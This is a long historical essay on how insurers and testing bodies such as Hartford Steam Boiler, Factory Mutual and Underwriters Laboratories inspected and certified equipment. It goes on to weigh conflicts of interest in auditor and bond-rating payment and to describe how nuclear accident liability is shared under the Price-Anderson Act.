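Hartford kept count of boiler explosions across the country. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives Hartford's total for 1880 as 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555. In the 1850s there had been one explosion every four days, or about 90 a year, so the annual number had nearly doubled despite the company's work. This is weak evidence against inspection, because the number of boilers had also grown a great deal and many were uninsured. A fair test would compare the explosion rates of insured and uninsured boilers, but Hartford's count for 1880 did not separate them.

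Between 1906 and 1915 Hartford's inspectors recorded about 1.69 million defects and called about 184,000 of them dangerous. Some of these would surely have led to explosions. In 1915, for example, inspectors classed all 40 boilers they found without a pressure gauge as dangerous. But these counts don't show how many explosions the inspections prevented, because a boiler can run for years with a dangerous defect, and an insurer that sells inspections has some reason to count generously.

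Fitch says that inspection lowers claims as a share of premiums, but again gives no comparison group. That share also changed for reasons unrelated to inspection. Boiler claims rose from about 11% of premiums in the late 1930s to 15.5% in 1941, as factories began running day and night.

A lower explosion rate among insured boilers would overstate what inspection achieved, because owners willing to pay for inspections were probably more careful to begin with and the insurer could refuse boilers in bad condition. In 1880 sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions, more than any other kind of business, and Fitch blames their high accident rate partly on poor care and management. If few sawmills bought policies, insured boilers would have looked safer even if inspection had no effect.

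Railways, which mostly did not insure their locomotive boilers, offer the most useful comparison. The boilers had a bad record until the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, took control of their design, construction and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions over the next year or two. The period is short and he gives no numbers, but the drop suggests that inspection prevented explosions and could do so without an insurer.

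### From company standards to state law

Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) had to decide which boilers it would insure, so it needed written requirements. HSB says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. This is the company's own account, but manufacturers had good reason to build boilers that their customers could insure.

A private standard did not bind owners who went without insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117 others. Massachusetts passed a law in 1907 creating a board to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a national code, first issued in 1914, which many states later made law.

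The insurers kept a role in the new system. Many states require regular inspections and accept one by an insurer's licensed inspector in place of a visit from a state official. The law requires the inspection and sets the rules the boiler must meet, while the insurer often carries out the inspection and the owner pays for it. Mandatory inspection removes much of the selection problem, since careless owners need one too.

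### The case for mutual ownership

Factory Mutual belonged to its customers, and some economists think this is why it took prevention more seriously than its rivals. Schneiberg sets out the argument, drawing on the legal scholar Henry Hansmann and others. Stock fire insurers in the nineteenth century made their money mainly by investing premiums, so they had reason to sell as many policies as possible, even at low prices and to poor risks. Policyholders could not easily tell whether enough money was left for claims. After a large fire, many insurers paid only part of what they owed or failed.

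Poaching also made prevention a poor investment for stock insurers. A member that leaves a mutual, by contrast, gives up its share of the refunds that prevention makes possible. *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard* (Smith and Stutzer, 1995) uses a formal model to make a related argument, that mutuals arose as an efficient way to handle moral hazard and uncertainty that affects all policyholders together.

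Ownership does much less to make each member careful. If one of the 20 mills in the example has a $5,000 fire, every member's refund falls by $250, including the burned mill's. Its owner therefore bears 5% of the loss, and would bear 0.1% in a mutual of 1,000 equal members. Refunds alone leave nearly all of the moral hazard in place. But ownership can give the insurer a lasting reason to inspect its members and refuse the careless ones.

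Mutuals have their own problems. Because many people share ownership, nobody may watch the managers closely. Some small mutuals collected money only after a loss, and members could refuse to pay. Schneiberg cites a 1906 trade-press report about an Ohio mutual that could not pay $1,400 in losses and whose members fought the bill for almost six years. Stock insurers circulated such stories to frighten customers, but more than 70% of the fire mutuals operating at the start of the twentieth century were still in business in 1929.

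Boiler insurance suggests that mutual ownership only partly explains why insurers inspect. The boiler insurers in Smith's figures were stock companies, and they still spent far more on inspection than on claims. Buyers wanted inspections every year, so investors could profit from providing them. Mutual ownership seems to matter more where a safeguard outlasts the policy and the savings would otherwise go to a rival insurer.

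### Whom the inspectors reached, and which losses came first

Sending an engineer to every site is expensive, and the cost does not fall much for a small customer. Fitch notes that each boiler cost more to inspect at a small plant, or in the South and West, where inspectors had to travel far. Factory Mutual dealt mainly with large plants. In the early twentieth century it consisted of only 29 companies, but by 1909 they covered more than $2 billion of property for customers such as Western Electric. Most of the roughly 2,000 other fire mutuals were tiny, and about half had less than $500 in assets. Fire insurers relied on Underwriters Laboratories for the equipment in ordinary shops and houses.

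These insurers were also mainly protecting property. Hartford's early policies covered only boilers, machinery and buildings, although it was the deaths that had alarmed the public. Liability cover for deaths and injuries came later, and in the standard policy that Smith describes it was an optional extra that excluded claims under workers' compensation law. The insurer paid from a single limit, first for the owner's property, then for the neighbours' property, and only then for people who had been hurt. With a limit of $50,000 and $45,000 of damage to the owner's plant, only $5,000 was left for everyone else.

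Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers thought $5,000 a boiler was a suitable average amount of cover. The Brockton explosion killed people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Fitch thought it impossible to predict when such disasters would happen or what they would cost, and compared them to earthquakes. He advised providing the best possible inspections. That was reasonable as prevention, but it gave insurers no way to work out what to charge.

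FM is still a mutual, formed from 42 companies that had merged into three by 1987 and into one in 1999. It reports that it insures one in three of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, and it runs large fire tests on a 1,600-acre research campus. HSB belongs to the German reinsurer Munich Re, according to HSB's *Hartford Steam Boiler Marks its 150th Anniversary*. It still sells inspection and insurance together, now for refrigeration, electrical and telecommunications equipment as well as boilers. Carrier Management (2023), a trade publication, describes HSB's work with internet-connected sensors, which can monitor equipment between inspections.

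## How fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories and what it tested

Hartford Steam Boiler could send an engineer to every boiler it insured, but fire insurers could not inspect every lamp socket and length of wire in the shops and houses they covered. By the 1880s, some of that equipment was starting fires. Thomas Edison had installed electric lighting at a Manhattan lithography firm in 1881, so an insurer setting premiums in 1891 had few past losses to go on, and the equipment kept changing.

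*A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) explains that insurers calculated fire premiums from schedules of the hazards in a building, and without accurate knowledge of a hazard, they had to guess its place in the schedule. The book is an early account but a friendly one, since Underwriters Laboratories held the copyright and William Merrill wrote the introduction.

Insurers first responded by writing rules for wiring. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, printed a short circular that left much to the inspector's judgement. In 1891 insurers and electrical companies jointly issued the first rules meant for the whole country, the forerunner of the National Electrical Code. Insurance inspectors reviewed the rules section by section in August 1892, and a larger meeting that December appointed an Electrical Committee to maintain them, run tests and advise members.

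These rules covered how to install equipment. An inspector could see whether a wire ran safely through a house, but he couldn't judge its rubber insulation or tell whether a fuse would work when needed. Brearley points out that the average inspector lacked the time, laboratory and training to find out.

### Merrill and the Chicago fair

Merrill's first job after graduating from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was as an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He urged the Board to test equipment before the public could buy it, but the Board refused.

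The World's Columbian Exposition, which opened in Chicago in May 1893, gave Merrill a second chance. Its builders had run miles of wire through buildings faced with jute and plaster, and in 1892 the fair's insurers considered refusing to cover it. The director of works responded by strengthening the fire brigade, improving the water supply and adding inspections. According to Underwriters Laboratories, two insurers' organisations in Chicago asked their Boston counterparts for an expert, and Merrill came. He followed the fire patrols around the site and checked the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms. The insurers covered the fair, at least partly because of his inspections. Small electrical fires continued during the fair.

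Accounts differ on who sent Merrill. Brearley writes that he arrived in 1893 as an electrician for the Chicago Underwriters' Association, and that his job included the city's automatic fire alarms. According to Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955), a group of New England insurers sent him to investigate fires at the fair. Brearley is more likely to be right, since he worked with Merrill's help, and the later version may confuse Merrill's old employer with his new one.

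### Who paid, and how much

Merrill's laboratory was a room above a fire insurance patrol station. Its bench, table, few chairs and electrical measuring instruments cost about $350 in total. Chicago's fire insurers backed it first. The Western Union, an association of insurers unrelated to the telegraph company, then joined them, and the laboratory became the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Some electrical manufacturers also contributed.

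The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon added a small allowance and let the bureau use its name. In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The bureau was incorporated in Illinois as Underwriters' Laboratories in November 1901. Two years later the National Board approved a larger sum for it, which paid for a site on East Ohio Street and a fireproof building.

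Accounts of the early years differ on names and dates. Wernick's encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* calls the western sponsor the Western Insurance Association. Brearley calls it the Western Union and warns readers not to confuse it with the telegraph company, which suggests that he had the name right. He dates the laboratory to 1893, while the company's later histories date it to 1894, the year of its first report. The dates could both be right if Merrill took the room in 1893 and issued the report in 1894.

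*Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a 1912 address in which George Babb, the National Board's president, told members that the Board had paid for the laboratory's buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. He said the laboratory charged manufacturers for the running costs of testing their products. In a letter to a National Board official, Merrill put the insurers' total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars and complained about press notices claiming that the Board made large annual payments towards the laboratory's operation. By the 1910s, then, the insurers' money had mostly gone into land, buildings and equipment. Wernick gives the laboratory a budget of $300,000 by 1905, which is hard to reconcile with Merrill's figure and may be a running total.

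### From asbestos paper to a ten-cent toaster

The maker of the asbestos paper in Merrill's first report sold it as "Noncombustible Insulation" and claimed that it did not absorb water. Merrill rejected the second claim, concluding that asbestos "cannot be considered a non-absorptive or an insulating material". Electrical insulation has to keep current in the wire as well as resist fire. Damp paper lets current leak, which can shock someone or heat nearby objects. An insurer that tested only whether the paper burned would have wrongly approved it as electrical insulation.

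Wernick and the company history give this result but don't describe Merrill's procedure or name an insurer that changed its terms because of it. The likely readers were Chicago underwriters. Merrill hired the son of a local inspection chief to manage his mailing lists, which he used to build a network of underwriters interested in the laboratory's work.

Merrill tested the asbestos paper for dangers that mattered to a fire insurer. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it, and Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work helped make the material popular in houses and schools. It also says asbestos saved many lives by resisting fire, but gives no figures. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so they had no financial reason to ask the laboratory to investigate it.

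Brearley describes a later test of an electric toaster that a manufacturer sold for ten cents. The toaster was a sheet-metal frame with a few wires across the top and an exposed heating ribbon, and it drew 580 watts. The engineers stood it on a plain pine board and put a square of asbestos where the bread would go. Within six minutes, flames surrounded the toaster. Over 25 minutes of testing, the heat destroyed about two inches of insulation on the supply wires, so the bare strands could touch the metal frame and make it live.

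The engineers called this approach the "worst treatment" test, because they handled a product as a careless owner might. They stalled motors with the current on. They tied down the foot switch of a washroom hand dryer, as if someone had left a bucket on it. Light switches had to survive 6,000 cycles on a machine that worked them about 20 times a minute. The test took five hours and matched about sixteen years of use every evening.

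### Why the insurers paid together

Any large insurer could have hired its own electrical engineer, but test results would have been of little use if kept secret, since contractors can't avoid a dangerous wire they don't know about. If the insurer had published the results, its rivals could have used them for free. Splitting the cost made each insurer's share tiny. If 200 insurers had divided the 1895 budget equally, each would have paid $15.

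In 1892 an engineer accidentally discovered calcium carbide, which made it easy to produce acetylene, a gas used for lighting. Manufacturers were soon selling crude acetylene generators that tended to explode. Insurers had the generators tested separately in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta and got conflicting reports. The National Board then moved all the testing to Chicago.

Stock insurers had shown little interest in preventing fires when Zachariah Allen's mutual began, but they were Merrill's main backers. They were unusually well placed to share costs because their local boards already employed inspectors on behalf of all the members. They also often fixed prices together, which may have made the laboratory easier to fund, since an insurer that paid for testing had less reason to fear that a rival would use the results to undercut it. Brearley doesn't mention this, and says the insurers were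 motivated by the need for accurate knowledge of hazards.

### How a test result reached the contractor

Merrill had no power to ban anything. At first, the list of products that met the rules took up a few pages at the back of the printed Code. Wernick dates the laboratory's first list of approved fittings to 1898 and mentions a flexible cord and a snap light fixture. In 1906 the laboratory took over the Code's list and began to issue it separately. By April 1922 it was more than 250 pages long.

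The list mattered because building owners wanted insurance at the best rate, and poor wiring could lose them that rate. Their contractors therefore had to follow the Code, and knew that the insurers' inspector, and often the city's, would look for products the laboratory had passed. Wholesalers stocked what contractors would buy, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for a test even if they didn't care what insurers thought of them.

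Brearley describes an auction in Brooklyn in early 1922 where dealers asked whether a case of electrical receptacles was approved. The auctioneer said it was, and the lot sold for $10 a hundred. The buyer then found that the receptacles were not on the list, so the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was $4. One auction is weak evidence of what a listing was generally worth, and some bidders may have bid less to punish the false claim. But Brearley's witness described most of those present as "the cheapest kind of dealers", who would not have paid extra unless their own customers cared.

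Merrill and his colleague William Robinson worried that engineers in the East would harshly criticise their first report on automatic sprinklers, so they went over it page by page at night. Instead, the makers of some of the standard sprinklers they had found fault with came to see them and began making the improvements.

Others resisted. In December 1911 a maker of fire hose, the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, sued the National Board, alleging that the Board had damaged its business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. Babb called it the first lawsuit of any kind in the Board's history. In April 1912 the judge struck out parts of the complaint but let others stand. One danger of joint testing is that the agreement among insurers that makes a test result effective can also look like a cartel deciding who may sell.

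The system worked without a national law, though local laws helped somewhat, since city inspectors used the same list. But Brearley admits that in 1923 the rules still differed from state to state, and even between townships in the same state. Like Hartford's boiler standards, the list also did not bind uninsured owners, and only a city inspector could stop them from using bad wire.

### Labels and factory visits

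A listing meant only that the laboratory had tested a sample. In a May 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association, Merrill said that even the most careful test of one sample was no lasting guide to a manufacturer's whole output (reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). By then 60% of the laboratory's work took place outside its own buildings. Its inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories in some 100 industries and attached labels only to goods that matched the approved sample.

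A council of outside experts reviewed the engineers' findings before a product could receive a label. In 1914 it had 22 members, including the head of the federal Bureau of Standards. Many members were insurance underwriters. Merrill thought that people with long experience of a product in use would draw better conclusions from a test than laboratory staff alone.

The laboratory published its first written standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, according to ULSE's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023). For each labelled product, the staff wrote a handbook of factory checks and gave the manufacturer a copy. An inspector compared the first batch with the handbook before he released any labels, then visited regularly, sometimes without warning. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting the laboratory. Engineers also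 retested goods bought from shops and wire taken from finished buildings.

One manufacturer with labelled products in twelve factories thought these visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than the laboratory's. The inspectors found that some factories were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods, which a single test of his best sample would not have revealed. He needed three years to fix these problems.

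The laboratory and the manufacturers argued for five years about rubber-covered wire, whose quality depended on a mixture of ingredients that buyers could not see. By 1912 they had agreed on factory inspections and labels. An inspector put many coils in a tank of water and applied 1,500 volts to all of them at once. If the rubber was cracked, current passed into the water and made it bubble violently.

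In a 1914 address, Merrill said the label service had started nine years earlier, which would be 1905. Wernick also gives 1905, for a label on a fire extinguisher, but Brearley gives 1906. Merrill counted a few thousand labels at the start, 30 million in 1912 and 40 million in 1913. Brearley reports 50 million a month by 1922.

Those numbers measure how widely the label spread, but they are weak evidence of how many fires it prevented. Brearley claims that the laboratory saved thousands of lives a year, but gives no estimate to support this. He also reports that American fire losses rose by more than 1,000% between 1865 and 1922, while the population rose by 200%. Losses might have risen faster without the laboratory, since there was far more property to burn and electricity in use, but nobody compared similar towns with and without labelled equipment.

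There is better evidence that the laboratory kept some dangerous products from being listed. About half of the products submitted around 1916 passed. Brearley adds that people once routinely blamed fires of unknown origin on "defective insulation" but had almost stopped by 1923. Better wire may be one reason, though people may also have become more careful about naming a cause.

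## How Underwriters Laboratories came to be paid by manufacturers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had manufacturers among its backers from the start. According to UL, makers of electrical equipment began asking Merrill after the Chicago fair how they could confirm that their products were safe. The 1901 charter let the laboratory sign contracts with manufacturers and recommend their goods to insurers. Insurers paid to set up and house the laboratory, but by about 1916 they had stopped supporting it directly.

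### When the insurers' money stopped

Labels made the change possible because Underwriters Laboratories could charge for them as long as a factory ran, whereas it could charge for a test only once. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill started the label service after the fire, apparently because he saw how easily people could sell worthless fire equipment. Manufacturers were already covering the running costs of testing by 1912, so fees must have overtaken the insurers' subsidy by then.

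The end of the subsidy is harder to date. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* places it 22 years after Merrill set up his laboratory, which points to 1916. But she also dates the opening of the London office to that year, and Merrill mentioned that office as already open in the May 1914 address that Schulte reprints. The safest reading is that the subsidy ended between 1914 and 1916.

The best financial record comes from a tax case, *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942), in which the United States Board of Tax Appeals considered whether UL owed income tax. The board found that the insurers had originally put in about $300,000. By late 1936, when UL reorganised as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, it had assets of $1.16 million and debts of about $200,000, even after paying $463,000 into staff pensions and disability cover that year.

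| UL's accounts | 1937 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from manufacturers | $1,820,187 | $1,688,093 |
| Refunds to label customers | −$80,834 | −$25,303 |
| Operating costs | −$1,416,712 | −$1,414,937 |
| Investment income | $15,023 | $15,486 |
| Other deductions | −$154,324 | −$158,296 |
| Net income | $183,339 | $105,042 |

After refunds, manufacturers supplied 99% of UL's income in both years. The trustees could charge the insurers dues but never needed to.

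### Manufacturers paid and insurers governed

The insurers kept control of UL long after they stopped funding it. Thirteen of its 15 trustees were officers of stock fire insurance companies, and the other two were UL's president and the general manager of the National Board. UL had 17 voting members. The National Board had 198 votes, one for each of its member companies, and the other 16 members had one vote each. In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit called UL "tightly controlled by the National Board". In 1955 *Popular Electronics* still described the National Board as UL's sponsor, while noting that charges to manufacturers were UL's only source of funds.

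Both tribunals decided that UL had to pay the tax. The tax board reasoned that the insurers received UL's lists and report cards without paying for the tests, and so didn't have to run their own. It added that buyers ultimately bore the cost through appliance prices. The appeals court thought any benefit to the public was incidental, and called UL's work "science for the sake of business". One member of the tax board dissented because he thought UL did the public a tremendous service. In 1954 Congress added testing for public safety to the purposes that can earn an exemption, and UL has kept its nonprofit status since.

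This was a very good deal for the insurers, because none of them had to pay for research that rivals could use for free. Trout and colleagues cite UL as evidence that insurers can work together on a new technology. The record supports this for UL's founding and governance, but the insurers' money was start-up capital, and UL needed another source of lasting income.

The insurers lost some information. In the early years a subscriber could pay $15 a year for summary cards that included criticisms of devices the laboratory had examined but not approved, according to Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 69.00* (2011). By the time of the tax case, UL reported a failure only to the manufacturer and published a list of only the products that passed. An underwriter who did not find a heater on the list could no longer tell whether it had failed or its maker had never submitted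 it. The ruling gives no reason for the change, but a manufacturer is much less likely to buy a test if the tester will announce a failure.

### How a manufacturer buys a UL mark

The procedure has stayed roughly the same since Merrill's time. A company that wants to sell a toaster applies to UL, describes the design and the factories that will make it, agrees to a fee, and sends samples. Engineers compare the construction with the published standard for that type of product and run the standard's tests, some of which simulate foreseeable misuse. If the toaster fails, the company still pays, but it can change the design and try again.

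If the toaster passes, UL writes a detailed description of the toaster and its components and lets the company apply the mark. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, typically four times a year, and compare the toasters being made with the description. If they differ, the company must correct the toasters or remove the mark. The company loses the mark if it stops paying or keeps making toasters that don't match, and UL can warn the public about products that carry the mark without permission.

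Manufacturers in many industries usually pay several thousand dollars per product for testing and wait about six months, according to a second encyclopedia entry published alongside *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. The entry also explains that UL's "listed" mark is for products that can be used on their own, while its "recognized" mark is for components used inside something else. UL objects when companies advertise a product as "UL approved", because approval belongs to the local or federal authority that enforces the rules. Those authorities often require testing by UL or a similar laboratory before they approve a product.

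Purchasers have never been able to order a UL test of a product. In the 1930s, UL refused to test products that purchasers sent in, even if they were willing to pay.

### What kept the laboratory strict

By the late 1930s UL had contracts with about 3,000 manufacturers that ran more than 4,000 factories. Fees averaged about $600 a year per manufacturer, so losing a typical customer cost UL about 0.03% of its income. Some customers were far larger than average, but few could have threatened UL by leaving.

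Manufacturers paid UL because its listing helped get their products accepted by other people. UL told them in a pamphlet that most American underwriters, and many public authorities, architects and building owners, accepted or required its listing. Stock insurers also gave motorists lower rates for listed fire extinguishers and locks. If underwriters and city inspectors had stopped trusting the list, the 3,000 manufacturers would have had no reason to pay. UL's trustees worked for companies that would have to pay for fires if UL passed bad products, and manufacturers could not vote them out.

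UL sometimes refused to list any manufacturer's version of a product. Electric irons became popular after 1912 but often started fires when people left them on, and Wernick writes that UL listed none until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control appeared. Those fourteen years of refusal are fairly good evidence of independence, but at the time insurers governed UL and it had few competitors.

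UL's nonprofit status probably did less to discourage lenient testing than it seems to. No owner could collect dividends from lenient tests, but UL still needed fees to pay its staff, and in 1937 it kept about 10% of its income as a surplus. Expecting to test a company's products for decades gives a laboratory more to lose from a scandal, but also more to lose from annoying the company.

The threat of lawsuits also gave UL a small part of an insurer's incentive to be accurate, since it could owe damages for a careless approval. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a negligence claim against UL over an extinguisher that exploded.

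### Circuit breakers and foam plastics

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a wire carries too much of it. From the 1950s the Federal Pacific Electric Company sold breakers under the name Stab-Lok, and builders put them in millions of American homes. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979. The following year, Reliance disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings for many of its breakers through deceptive practices, and most of the breakers lost their listings.

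The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, confirmed that some breakers failed UL's calibration tests. It closed the case in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous in use, saying that the data needed would cost several million dollars. In 2005 a New Jersey court found that the company had knowingly sold breakers that had not passed the tests their labels implied. Some home insurers now refuse to cover a house with one of these panels until the owner replaces the panel.

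It is hard to blame this mainly on who paid UL, because a dishonest manufacturer could also have deceived an insurer's laboratory. But the factory visits were meant to catch differences between the sample and the product, and in this case they failed to do so for years.

The dispute over foam plastics was about the test itself. UL's engineers had developed a 25-foot tunnel to measure how fast flame spread along a material over ten minutes, and builders and code officials came to rely on the results. Polyurethane and polystyrene foams could score well in this and other tests, and their makers advertised some of them as "non-burning" or "self-extinguishing". But real fires in foam-lined rooms could be fast and severe. A foam may melt away from the flame in a tunnel, whereas the corner of a room traps heat and keeps the foam burning.

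In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive selling, brought a complaint against the plastics industry's trade association, about two dozen manufacturers and the American Society for Testing and Materials, which published versions of the tests. The commission alleged that the tests did not predict how foam would behave in a real fire and that the industry knew it. Under the settlement, the manufacturers gave up the misleading terms and paid for a $5 million research programme. A laboratory can apply a standard honestly and still mislead people if the standard measures the wrong thing. Manufacturers have no reason to pay for research that would expose the problem unless someone demands it.

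### Whether the arc-fault standard reduced fires

People often cite UL's standard for arc-fault breakers as an example of a standard that prevents fires. An ordinary breaker trips on an overload or a short circuit, but a cable pierced by a nail can produce sparks hot enough to ignite wood while drawing too little current to trip the breaker. An arc-fault breaker contains electronics that detect the current pattern of such an arc and switch the circuit off. UL published its standard for these breakers, UL 1699, in 1999. The National Electrical Code required them for bedroom circuits in new homes from 2002, and later editions extended the rule to most living areas.

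The Consumer Product Safety Commission has estimated that these breakers could prevent more than half of the electrical fires in American homes if every home had them. This is an engineering estimate, not a measurement of fires they have already prevented.

So far, the national figures give little evidence of a large effect. The National Fire Protection Association estimates that home fires in the United States roughly halved between 1980 and 2000, before the rule took effect, and have fallen only slightly since. Smoke alarms, safer heaters and less smoking probably explain much of the earlier fall.

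A large effect would be surprising, because the rule applies mostly to new homes and the commission's research found wiring fires disproportionately common in houses more than 40 years old. Suppose 10% of homes have the breakers, those homes would account for 3% of wiring fires without them, and the breakers prevent half of those fires. Total wiring fires would then fall by 1.5%, too small a drop to detect in the yearly numbers.

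Some states have removed the arc-fault breaker requirement from their codes, so a researcher could compare houses of the same age and size on either side of a state line. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to believe that the breakers prevent some fires, but not that they caused the national decline. The code requirement matters more than the certification. UL's standard defined what counts as an arc-fault breaker, but few builders would have bought one without the rule, and the National Association of Home Builders opposed expanding it because of the cost. The rule gave manufacturers, who pay UL for the tests, a compulsory market.

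### Rival laboratories and a stock-market listing

UL now competes with other laboratories for manufacturers' business. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, set up a scheme to accredit private laboratories to certify electrical and other equipment used at work. About twenty organisations now take part, including Intertek, CSA Group and the German TÜV companies. The mutual insurer FM also has an accredited laboratory, which charges manufacturers. The laboratories must be independent of the companies whose products they test, and OSHA audits them.

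A manufacturer unhappy with one laboratory can therefore go to another. This should lower fees and waiting times, but it also makes it easier to leave a strict tester. The main protection is that accredited laboratories test against the same published standards, many of them written by UL. Laboratories therefore have less room to be lenient about what they test than about how thoroughly they test it.

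In 2012 UL moved testing and certification into a for-profit company, and since 2022 the group has had three parts. UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that does safety research. UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes the standards. UL Solutions sells testing, inspection and certification. In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement sold about $946 million of UL Solutions shares in an offering that listed the company on the New York Stock Exchange and valued it at about $7 billion. UL Standards & Engagement kept control through shares with ten votes each.

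Investors can now profit from UL's fees, which the 1936 charter forbade, but the profit margin is similar. UL Solutions earned about 10% after tax in 2023 ($276 million on revenue of $2.68 billion), and the nonprofit earned about 10% in 1937 before the disputed tax. Oversight has changed more than the margin. Fire insurers, who had to pay for fires, once held most of the trustees' seats. The nonprofit that now controls UL Solutions writes many of the standards the company's customers have to meet, and it gains when the company sells more certificates.

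### An experiment with pollution auditors

UL's history cannot show how the source of payment affects a tester, because so much else changed at the same time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that gives better evidence. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

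The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the regulator assigned an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new system, so the result does not come just from better auditors joining it.

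The plants also reduced their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This is unusually good evidence that more honest testing can reduce harm, although here it did so through a regulator that could punish the plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Random assignment alone would have removed the fear of losing a client, and the repeat measurements would have made lying riskier no matter who paid. The old system in Gujarat was also much weaker than UL's, because a plant could replace its auditor the next year and no insurer stood to lose money from a false report.

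### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, made the same change as UL, but the investors who had been their customers never controlled them. Until about 1970, investors paid for subscriptions to manuals of ratings. Cheap photocopying made the manuals easy to share, and the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

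Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower quality, where an agency had the most to gain from rating generously. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since investors who pay for ratings may prefer cautious ones, but the pattern fits a conflict of interest.

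The worst failure came decades later, with securities built from home mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Falling house prices, poor models and the market for ratings all had much to do with these downgrades. A small number of banks brought the agencies a large share of these deals, and a bank that disliked a proposed rating could take the deal to another agency.

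## Nuclear insurance pools and their plant inspections

When American power companies planned their first nuclear plants in the 1950s, insurers had no accident record to study, unlike fire insurers and bond raters, who could study past fires and defaults. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst accident could kill about 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover.

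Insurers formed a pool in 1956, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which offered $60 million of coverage. These figures come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for Congress. ANI largely supplied the report's account of the insurance market. A pool limits what each insurer can lose, though it can't make up for the missing loss history. A member with a 2% share of a $500 million policy can lose at most $10 million on it, and does not have to cover for another member that fails to pay.

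ANI had 23 members in 2019. They kept 66% of the exposure on each policy and passed 27.1% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the plant operators own. More than a quarter of the pool's risk therefore went back to its own customers. Several members left after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the policies cover terrorism, and one left after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

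Insurers also exclude nuclear accidents from all other American property and liability policies, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. A family whose house becomes uninhabitable after an accident has to claim on the plant's insurance, not its own. This removes most of the accumulation risk for members of the pool, because an accident will not also bring in claims on thousands of their house and business policies.

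### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost

A $60 million policy was far too small for the accident Brookhaven had described. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. The pool would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million.

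In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on reactor operators. If an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, every operator of a large reactor must contribute. The charge is called a retrospective premium because operators owe it only after the accident. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, and 80 charges of $5 million plus the $160 million that the pool then offered came to $560 million. The federal guarantee for large reactors ended at that point, though it survives for small ones.

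The NRC's figures for July 2025 give the following layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | Insurers in the pool | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium | Operators of the 95 covered reactors | About $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same operators | About $7.9 million per reactor, $0.75 billion in all |
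| Anything further | Congress, if it chooses | No fixed amount |

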